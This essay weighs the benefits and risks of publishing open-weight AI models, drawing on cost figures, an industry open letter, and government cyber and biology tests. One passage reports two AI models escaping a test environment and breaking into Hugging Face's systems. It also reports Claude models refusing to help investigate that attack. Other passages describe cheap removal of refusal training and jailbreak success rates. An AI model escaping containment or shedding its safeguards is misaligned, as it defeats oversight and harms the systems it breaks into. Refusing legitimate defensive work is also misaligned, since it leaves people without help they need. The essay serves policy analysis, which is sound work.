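Societies have long let people learn at some risk to others, under rules that vary with the danger. A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, then often to thousands. An ethics committee approves the plan, the participants consent, and in large trials an independent board can recommend stopping early. Society accepts the remaining risk because no laboratory test can fully predict what a drug will do in a human body. Doctors still discover some rare side effects only after the drug is on sale.

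Student pilots fly with an instructor who can take over the controls. They fly alone only once the instructor judges them ready, and in the United States they may not carry passengers. Airline pilots practise engine fires in a simulator so they can learn the procedure without endangering anybody. People on the ground never agreed to have beginners flying overhead, but the risk to each of them is tiny and trained pilots make everyone safer.

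A chemistry set requires no licence. The child and the parents accept the risk of burnt fingers, and the manufacturer leaves out anything that could seriously hurt the neighbours. Manufacturers have not always been so careful. In 1950 the American toy company A. C. Gilbert sold an "atomic energy" set containing samples of uranium ore.

In all three cases, the rules tighten as the possible harm to outsiders becomes more serious or harder to undo, and people must use a safer way of learning where one exists. By that standard, a company that tries a chatbot on its own meeting notes needs no more permission than the owner of a chemistry set. An agent that submits forms should first be tested on dummy sites, and a person should then approve each real submission. An AI that chooses treatments or decides on benefits should be tried in stages, with a rule for stopping and, where possible, consent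 from the people affected.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a developer may replace an AI model within months, whereas an approved drug remains the same molecule for decades. Each replacement requires repeating at least part of the trial. Consent is also harder to get from the owner of a website, who doesn't know that an agent is about to visit, than from a patient, who can sign a form.

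None of these rules depends much on how people get the model. A bad hospital letter does a patient the same harm whether it came from a hosted model or from downloaded weights. For well-meant use, premise 5 therefore supports wide access to models, with stricter conditions on particular uses. Developers also have some responsibility. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that ordinary use of both open and closed models carries foreseeable risks, and that developers should have to reduce them whether or not they publish the weights. Developers of open-weight models can choose what goes into a model before release, but they largely can't supervise how people use it afterwards.

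### The cost of waiting

Supporters of wide access can reply that caution also harms people. Some people with acne wait weeks for an appointment, and claimants wait while a backlog grows. Doctors and caseworkers also make mistakes when they work without AI. A fair measure of H is therefore the change from present practice, which can be negative.

Take again the council with 4,000 case files a year. Suppose its caseworkers leave out a serious fact in 3% of summaries, or 120 files, and an AI would do so in 2%, or 80. Every year of delay then costs 40 people an avoidable error. A fifteen-week test costs about 12. But if the AI's true rate is 5%, adopting it untested adds 80 errors over a year in which nobody notices. Let q be the chance that the AI is the worse one. Testing first leads to fewer expected errors if:

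80q > 12(1 − q), or q > 0.13

So the council should test first if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-eight chance that the AI is worse. It can test the AI without exposing anyone to its errors by having it summarise real files while caseworkers continue to rely on their own summaries. If the present system were much worse, or people were dying while they waited, the same calculation could favour using the AI immediately. The reply is a good reason to test quickly, and to accept more risk in emergencies, but it doesn't justify never measuring the errors.

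Prohibition also tends to produce more of Mollick's "secret cyborgs". A doctor who uses AI through a private account exposes patients to the same errors as a doctor in a pilot, but also puts their privacy at risk and leaves the hospital with no record to help trace a mistake. Mollick's figures don't show how much hidden use affects patients or claimants, but the alternative to a supervised pilot is probably some hidden use of AI rather than none.

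This objection is strong against a ban but weaker against conditions on use. A hospital can give its doctors an approved tool and allow it for letters but not for doses. The conditions have to be light enough that doctors prefer the approved tool to their own accounts. If a committee takes a year to approve a pilot, doctors will probably use their own accounts instead.

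## What downloadable weights add for users and researchers

Doctors at a hospital learn to draft letters with a hosted model in much the same way as with a downloaded one. Downloading the model changes who sees the patient records, who can alter or withdraw the model, what it costs to run and how closely researchers can study it, but only some of these advantages help people become more expert.

### What an organisation gains

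An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can test it on confidential records without sending them to anyone else. This mainly helps the organisation judge whether the model suits its work. Many organisations can test a hosted model on such records under a suitable privacy contract, but some can't. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads.

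A downloaded model also works without a connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and, without a signal, get a diagnosis from a model on the phone. For a search and rescue drone, the delay in sending data to a distant data centre and back may be unacceptable, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

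Weights also let an organisation adapt a model to its own work, so its staff can learn to change the model as well as write good instructions for it. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model usually can't take the result elsewhere. Few organisations do this work alone. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, based its report on business use of AI, *2026* (2026), on a survey of 400 American decision-makers. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, the share of AI developers who do their own post-training rose from 6% to 10% in a year, and 91% of those rely on outside partners. Most of them therefore buy some of the skill they need.

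Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, so they protect an organisation from interruptions like the one in June 2026, when customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for about three weeks. Test results also stay valid for as long as the organisation keeps the version it tested, though it has to repair any faults in that version itself.

Open-weight models cost less to run, so staff can try AI on tasks that would not justify the price of a frontier model and learn more about where it is useful. In Menlo's figures, the average price per million tokens is about $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. The averages cover different tasks and models of different sizes, so an organisation that switched to open models would not necessarily save 80%.

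Owning the machines is a separate decision. The nineteen chips needed to load GLM-5.3 at full precision would cost about $475,000 at the early-2025 price, or roughly $13,200 a month over three years. The break-even point is:

tokens per month (in millions) = monthly cost of the chips ÷ price per million tokens

Buying the chips breaks even at about 19 billion tokens a month compared with using the average closed model. Compared with using an open model hosted by another company, the break-even point is about 100 billion, excluding electricity and staff and assuming the chips could handle the traffic. Most of the saving comes from price competition between companies that may all host the same weights, so customers can benefit without downloading anything.

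### The open letter of July 2026

American technology companies made the best-known recent case for open weights in a letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The signatories do not mention China. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and not confuse ordinary distillation with theft.

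Downloadable weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on an open model without training one from scratch, and keep expensive frontier models for problems that need them. This makes sense if the cheaper model is good enough. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business software company DevRev, said in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) that open and frontier models did almost equally well on his company's benchmark of business tasks. The gap is wider in expert professional work. In Mozilla's September figures, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 92 points on a rating system borrowed from chess. That lead corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

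Second, they claim that open weights strengthen competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. Third, they claim that customers gain control because they can keep their data, adapt their models and avoid depending on one provider.

Lock-in, or dependence on a provider, is less of a problem for some customers than the letter implies. Vercel, which helps developers run web applications, operates a gateway to many different models. It writes in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that switching models takes a one-line change. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. People who use a chat page can find it harder to leave, because the provider holds more of their history and context each month. Open weights help with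 this only if the new system can read the old records, so a right to export those records may help an ordinary user as much.

The fourth claim is that defenders need models of comparable strength because attackers use advanced AI. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which signed the letter soon afterwards. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened. An approved account with fewer safeguards might have worked just as well, but Hugging Face would have needed one before the emergency.

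Finally, the signatories argue that openness makes AI safer, because many outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse once the weights are released.

Tom's Hardware notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Many of them profit when other people's models are cheap and plentiful. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, Microsoft rents out computing power, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that build on them. Google and OpenAI joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Both offer mostly closed models, and signing did not commit either company to publishing weights. The list later grew to about 270 names, including Nolla Health, the company behind Utah's prescribing pilot.

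Anthropic did not sign. It has an interest in the success of closed models, since it received 65% of the money spent through Vercel's gateway in July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

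### What researchers can examine

Weights are most valuable to people who study models. A researcher who has them can record the numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers and see whether the answer changes. A hosted service normally returns only the answer. Weights also let another team repeat an experiment exactly, even years later, by running the same model. Both advantages improve researchers' ability to evaluate AI.

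Not every researcher has to run the model themselves, however. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility whose shared machines let researchers examine and alter the internal calculations of open-weight models without buying hardware. One well-run facility can serve many universities, though someone still has to publish the weights.

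James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thinks the letter does not go far enough for science. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he calls a release of weights alone "open distribution". People can run the model, but they don't learn what the developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. His institute wants developers to release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least an account of the data thorough enough for outsiders to audit. Without these, he argues, researchers cannot study, for example, how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions.

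Ai2, which builds the Olmo models, published a similar view on the day of the letter. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists studies for which it says a fully open model was essential. In one, Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints to show that paraphrased test questions in the training data can make models seem to progress faster than they do, because a model may answer those questions from memory. A researcher with only the weights would see the high score but couldn't search the training data for the questions. Other researchers used Olmo 3 and a tool for searching its training text to investigate how models reason about drug names.

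This research matters to hospitals, which might otherwise choose a model because of a score that came partly from memorized answers. It also supports Landay's main point, since a model's internal calculations don't record which documents produced them. But researchers who have the weights without the data can still look inside a model and test whether a particular calculation causes a particular answer, so the institute goes too far when it describes them as observing a finished system only from the outside. Findings about Olmo 3, a fairly small model, may not hold for models twenty or more times its size.

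Those larger models don't come with the evidence Landay wants. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A law protecting open-weight releases would therefore protect many useful tools, but by itself it would do little to open the strongest models to full scientific study.

### Competition and market power

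In *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that even very open AI models leave power in the hands of large technology companies. A start-up can download a model for free, but it still needs chips, data, skilled workers and a way to reach customers, and a few companies control much of this. Those companies can also profit from the improvements outsiders make to a free model. Tan and colleagues take up this argument, calling weights "inert" without the computing power, further training and staff that turn them into a service.

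Supporters of open models answer that closed ones concentrate power even more. When the best open models were much weaker, the British policy institute Chatham House argued that without open models, local councils, schools and small charities would have to accept whatever a few corporations offered. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training a new one, so smaller companies could enter the market.

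Vercel's data give some support to both sides. DeepSeek's share of the tokens on its gateway rose from under 1% in April 2026 to about a quarter in July, more than twice Google's share. But the four largest frontier developers still received 89% of the spending, down from at least 93% in each of the previous seven months. Open models have made the cheap part of the market much more competitive but have only begun to affect the expensive part.

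The open part of the market is concentrated too. 观察者网 reports that in Menlo's survey, Chinese models received 89% of what American companies spent on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%. Meta's Llama, the leading Western model, received 7%. Companies that use Kimi still depend less on Moonshot than they would on a closed provider, because other companies can keep hosting the published weights if Moonshot stops releasing new ones, though someone else would have to train the next model.

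Distribution may also become a source of power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Huang, who co-wrote the July letter, promises that the site will support every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would also learn which models and datasets are becoming popular (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

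Widder, Whittaker and West are right that downloadable weights do little to change the chip market. But that is a weak reason to restrict open models, because a restriction would reduce competition between developers without adding any between chipmakers.

### How much organisations use open models

Business use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026, but estimates of its size differ widely. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that Databricks, a data software company, found that the models' share of tokens quadrupled in four months. Databricks' index uses anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations that use its gateway (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026).

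| Source | Whose use | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, on Databricks | Organisations using its gateway | July to November 2026 | 7.3% to 30.9% | Not reported |
| Vercel | Applications using its gateway | April to July 2026 | 11% to 36% | Under 4% to 8.6% |
| Menlo Ventures | Businesses | 2025 to 2026 | 11% to 19% | 4% in 2026 |

Databricks and Vercel both signed the letter, while Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which may partly explain why Menlo reports the lowest recent open share. The populations also differ. Vercel's customers are developers who have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. Gillin reports that the open share on Vercel reached 56% in August, but that figure would be a poor guide to what hospitals or councils do.

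Token counts also overstate the importance of cheap models, because companies give them long, repetitive jobs. An AI agent that reads the same files fifty times uses far more tokens than a lawyer who asks one difficult question.

None of these figures measures how many organisations run a model themselves. Vercel counts only the models of four developers that also host them. A company that uses DeepSeek this way has hosted access to an open-weight model and still sends its data to an outside host. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that businesses will adopt open models faster than they start running them themselves, since specialist hosts can manage the machines.

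SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. More of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but only 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. In Mozilla's breakdown, 27% complained of infrastructure or computing costs, 24% of maintenance and 23% of deployment, while only 17% said the models were not good enough.

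Larger companies do not appear to cope better with these difficulties. Production rates for open models stayed between 53% and 57% across company sizes, while those for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. SlashData concludes that better tools would help more than bigger budgets. Large companies may also prefer closed models. In an Andreessen Horowitz survey reported by The Decoder early in 2026, more than a third of companies did, citing faster improvement, a shortage of in-house talent and data security. The investor later signed the open letter, so this result ran against its own position.

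### A charity and a national health service

A housing charity whose 20 staff each send a model 50 requests a day, 20 days a month, would use 100 million tokens a month at 5,000 tokens per request. This would cost about $70 a month at Menlo's average price for closed models and $13 at its average for open ones. If the staff used Claude Fable 5.2 for everything, and a fifth of the tokens were output, the monthly bill would be $1,440. The charity could save a useful amount by choosing a cheaper model, but it would save nothing by buying chips. It has no engineer to install updates or notice a break-in, so its clients' records might well be safer with a reputable host.

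A national health service with 200,000 staff working in the same way would use a trillion tokens a month. The difference between the two average prices would then be $570,000 a month, or about $6.8 million a year, which would pay for a substantial technical team. The team could keep patient records on the service's own machines, adapt a model to the service's abbreviations and keep the same version throughout a trial. It could also test the model with its refusals removed, which few hosts would allow. Having the weights would therefore let an organisation of this size evaluate AI much better.

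Tan and colleagues propose that public bodies provide the computing power and staff that make open models usable. If the health service hosted a model for every hospital and clinic in the country, a rural surgery could use it without owning the hardware to run it. The health service would hold the weights, and the surgery's doctors would have hosted access.

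## What is given up when weights are released

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, see what people do with it or keep its safeguards in place. Anyone who has downloaded it, whether a health service or a criminal, can run it privately for as long as they like.

### Loss of control

A developer that regrets a release can ask Hugging Face and similar sites to take the weights down, but it can't recall the copies that people already have. Limiting who receives the weights may not help for long either. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites that release as a sign that such limits are hard to enforce. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan,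 Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

The permanence of a release matters most when people discover a dangerous ability afterward. Suppose researchers learn in March that a model released in January is unexpectedly good at breaking into hospital networks. A developer that hosts the model can add a filter within days, but one that has published the weights can do little except warn the hospitals. A decision to wait is easier to correct, because a developer that withholds the weights in January can still publish them in June.

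Developers also can't see most uses of a model once its weights are released, though hosting companies may be able to. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company that specialises in hosting models knows which ones its customers run, so it could work with the developer to look for abuse. Many users of a model as large as GLM-5.3 will probably use such a host. But a careful attacker can choose a host that doesn't look for abuse, or run a compressed copy at home.

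Monitoring can be valuable even after other safeguards have failed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. The company noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. If the group had run a downloaded model instead, the victims would have had to discover the attacks themselves.

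The safeguards that remain in the weights are mostly refusal training, which anyone who has the weights can often reverse easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of reversing it in GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Most people don't have to do it themselves, since Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of models on Hugging Face from which somebody has deliberately removed the refusals. Standard tests also often miss the damage that well-meaning fine-tuning does to safeguards, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters should check the safeguards again afterwards.

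### Marginal risk

None of this shows that a particular release does harm. Nobody can recall a model that is good only at translating menus, and nobody needs to. What matters is the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it. Take the threat that criminals will use a new open-weight model to lock the records of medical clinics and demand a ransom:

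1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they are small gangs with some technical skill.
2. Establish the existing risk. Such gangs already attack clinics, using hacking tools that anyone can get.
3. List the existing defences, such as backups, security updates and the police.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The model might let gangs attack more clinics, or succeed more often.
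5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps by using the same model to find weaknesses first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step is easier to follow with numbers:

expected damage per year = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

All the figures below are invented.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage |
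|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 2% | £100,000 | £2 million |
| Hosted access with imperfect safeguards | 1,500 | 2.5% | £100,000 | £3.75 million |
| Weights released, clinics do nothing | 3,000 | 3% | £100,000 | £9 million |
| Weights released, clinics improve their defences | 3,000 | 1.5% | £100,000 | £4.5 million |

Compared with no release at all, publishing the weights adds £7 million a year if the clinics do nothing and £2.5 million if they respond. If the developer would otherwise have offered hosted access, publishing adds £5.25 million before the clinics respond, because the gangs would have got some help from the hosted model anyway. People who disagree about a model's marginal risk may be comparing it with different alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues recommend considering more than one alternative, and warn against assuming that a hosted model's safeguards work.

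A release can also do harm by making attacks cheaper, even if no single attack becomes more likely to succeed. In AISI's tests, one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but at that price a gang can afford many failed attempts.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They also made two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and there was no evidence that they had successfully used open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular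 person, run them on a phone and ignore the restrictions that a hosted service would impose.

The assessment of software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. It predicted that marginal risk would change as models improved. It also notes that its method leaves out unforeseen dangers and does not weigh the risks of a release against the benefits. A model that adds £2.5 million of expected damage might still be worth publishing if it saves the clinics £20 million.

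### The moving baseline

Marginal risk depends on what already exists, and each release changes that. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the expected damage to clinics by 15% over the level before it. Starting from £2 million, the first adds £300,000. After the tenth, expected damage is:

£2 million × 1.15¹⁰ ≈ £8.1 million

Each developer can truthfully report that its model made only a modest difference, even though the total has risen from £2 million to £8.1 million. If all ten models are judged only against their immediate predecessors, nobody has to defend the whole increase.

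OpenAI used this kind of comparison in 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. The company released the model after fine-tuning a copy for malicious tasks and concluding that the copy was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In their opinion piece, Özcan and colleagues call this approach sensible but object that it measures danger against "a moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

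*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model called Beam, still defines cyber risk partly by comparison with other models. A "Limited" rating means, in part, that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The top rating, "Critical", requires that the model contribute decisively to serious harm that would have been impossible with an already released open model or with a frontier model lacking robust safeguards. One company's careless release can therefore lower the risk rating of another company's later model.

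This method does answer the question that an individual developer faces. If nine similar models are already in circulation, withholding the tenth protects the clinics very little. A government, by contrast, can influence the whole series. It could keep a fixed reference point, such as the tools available in January 2024, and publish the accumulated change alongside each model's own contribution. It would need to adjust the reference point for better defences. Otherwise, the latest developer would get the blame for damage that clinics had since learned to prevent.

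### Tests of Kimi K3 and the GLM models

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. They used two main tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

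| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. They called the results preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there probably overstates what the model could do against a well-run company.

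The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is also less reassuring than it seems, because a criminal may find a weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The testers switched off many of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why the model did so much worse at hacking than on general tests. An American official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, safeguards on hosted models can also limit what open-weight models learn through distillation.

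Accounts of GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to conflict. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that the model refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which could serve both research and harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests it was given, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals.

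The difference probably lies in how the requests were worded. CAISI's malicious requests stated a harmful purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten practical attack-building tasks without stating such a purpose, the model refused none. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test measured how willing the model was to answer and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI treats all these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs it on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

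GLM-5.3 was a much bigger step, more than doubling its predecessor's ExploitBench score. Vonk summarises tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts at the same kind of flaw, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6% and GLM-5.2 in none.

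Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the release significantly increases what attackers can do, though defenders can benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but others also found the model unusually capable. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, and the security firm Irregular recorded its best result yet for an open model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once.

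These tests measure ability, which is only part of Kapoor and colleagues' fourth step. To estimate the actual increase in damage, we would have to know how many attackers use the model, how often they succeed, and what they would have used without it. That is harder to learn for a downloaded model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't monitor how it is used. Even so, the test results show that the 2024 judgement that open models add little to the search for software flaws is out of date.

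### Trials with novices in biology

A harmful plan in biology, unlike one in hacking, has to work in a laboratory as well as on a computer. Two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited in 2024 found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information relevant to a biological attack. More recent trials measured whether language models helped novices do better work.

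*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, using tasks done entirely on a computer. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and over 17% for those with models. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to compare odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about 3.5. Novices with models often came close to experts or outperformed them. On one set of long questions about viruses, novices with and without models scored about the same.

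The laboratory results were much less striking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed all five tasks, but only around 6% of participants did so, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with models did slightly better on most individual tasks.

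Together, the trials suggest that by mid-2025 AI helped novices far more with questions on a screen than with practical work, though better models may have changed this since. The trials compared using language models with using the internet alone, so they don't show how much more help downloadable weights give than hosted access. Publishing weights adds little if a hosted model would have given the same help, but the whole effect counts towards the marginal risk of release if the hosted model's safeguards would have blocked that help.

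### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Supporters of open weights argue that the same abilities help defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems built to stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in when closed models refused to help. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the case, arguing that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

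Defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, and they can search for flaws before anyone attacks. A software maker that fixes a flaw can protect every customer who installs the update. But if a model finds the same 100 flaws for both sides and a hospital fixes 95 of them, an attacker still has five ways in. Fast updates matter more than which side has the better model, and many hospitals run equipment that they can't easily update.

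Amodei made a similar objection to the July open letter. In his 27 July reply, published by Anthropic, he agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

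His main example is biology. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help people turn dangerous viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and treatments would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Defenders in biology have to manufacture something and persuade millions of people to take it, which can't be done overnight like a software update.

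Amodei wants governments to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree at least on biological weapons. He doesn't call for a ban on open models. Banning American businesses from using them would not reduce misuse, he argues, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse them.

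This proposal would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but a company with closed models would pass more easily because it can point to monitoring and filters. Tests before release measure what a model can do much better than they predict who will benefit. No laboratory can show how quickly thousands of hospitals will install updates. The hardest disagreements begin over which result should stop a release, and the reply doesn't specify one.

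### How much evidence a restriction needs

The opposing view is that governments should allow powerful open models unless they have good evidence against them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It assesses risk by the probability of harm, the size of the harm, and confidence in the estimate. A restriction based on speculation could make everyone dependent on a few companies without preventing any attacks.

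The essay also argues that the developer doesn't have to stop every misuse, because security companies can fix flaws, banks can block payments, and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials. The essay's claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages was easier to defend in August 2025 than after the cyber tests of 2026. But the argument about other defences still applies, and step five of the marginal-risk method requires assessors to consider them.

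Closed models don't prevent misuse either. The attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025 used its own hosted model. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since criminals could get some of the same help from closed models, publishing weights adds less risk than it would if those models were secure. It still adds some risk, because a company can repair a hosted model for all its users at once.

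For rare disasters, nobody can obtain the evidence that the AI Frontiers essay requires. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five people a year try to start a pandemic, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and that a pandemic would cause £10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £50 million a year. If a release raised each person's chance to one in 100,000, the expected damage would rise to £500 million a year. No trial could measure either probability, so a regulator that waited for confident evidence would not act until after a disaster. But anyone can justify almost any restriction by inventing a slightly larger probability, which is why the essay requires confidence.

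The two sides disagree less about testing than their language suggests. AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI, and document their decisions. When the results are unclear, AI Frontiers would allow the release, whereas Özcan and colleagues, in *Beyond the Binary*, would have developers open a model only with credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks.

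Applying the same release rule to every model seems wrong. Few models can plausibly contribute to a pandemic, and for the rest, a mistaken ban is probably more likely than a mistaken release. Where a release could help cause mass deaths, it is reasonable to expect the developer to supply evidence that it is safe, because the damage would be so large and the release can't be undone. Hacking falls between these cases, since people can recover from the losses most attacks cause, but an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill.

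### Safeguards built into the weights

The disagreement would matter less if developers could publish models that stayed safe no matter who used them. Developers can try to achieve this by filtering the training data, removing documents on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it and there is less to recover later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the British institute and elsewhere did this for material related to biological threats, using models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models were much harder to teach the subject afterwards than models with earlier kinds of protection, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it.

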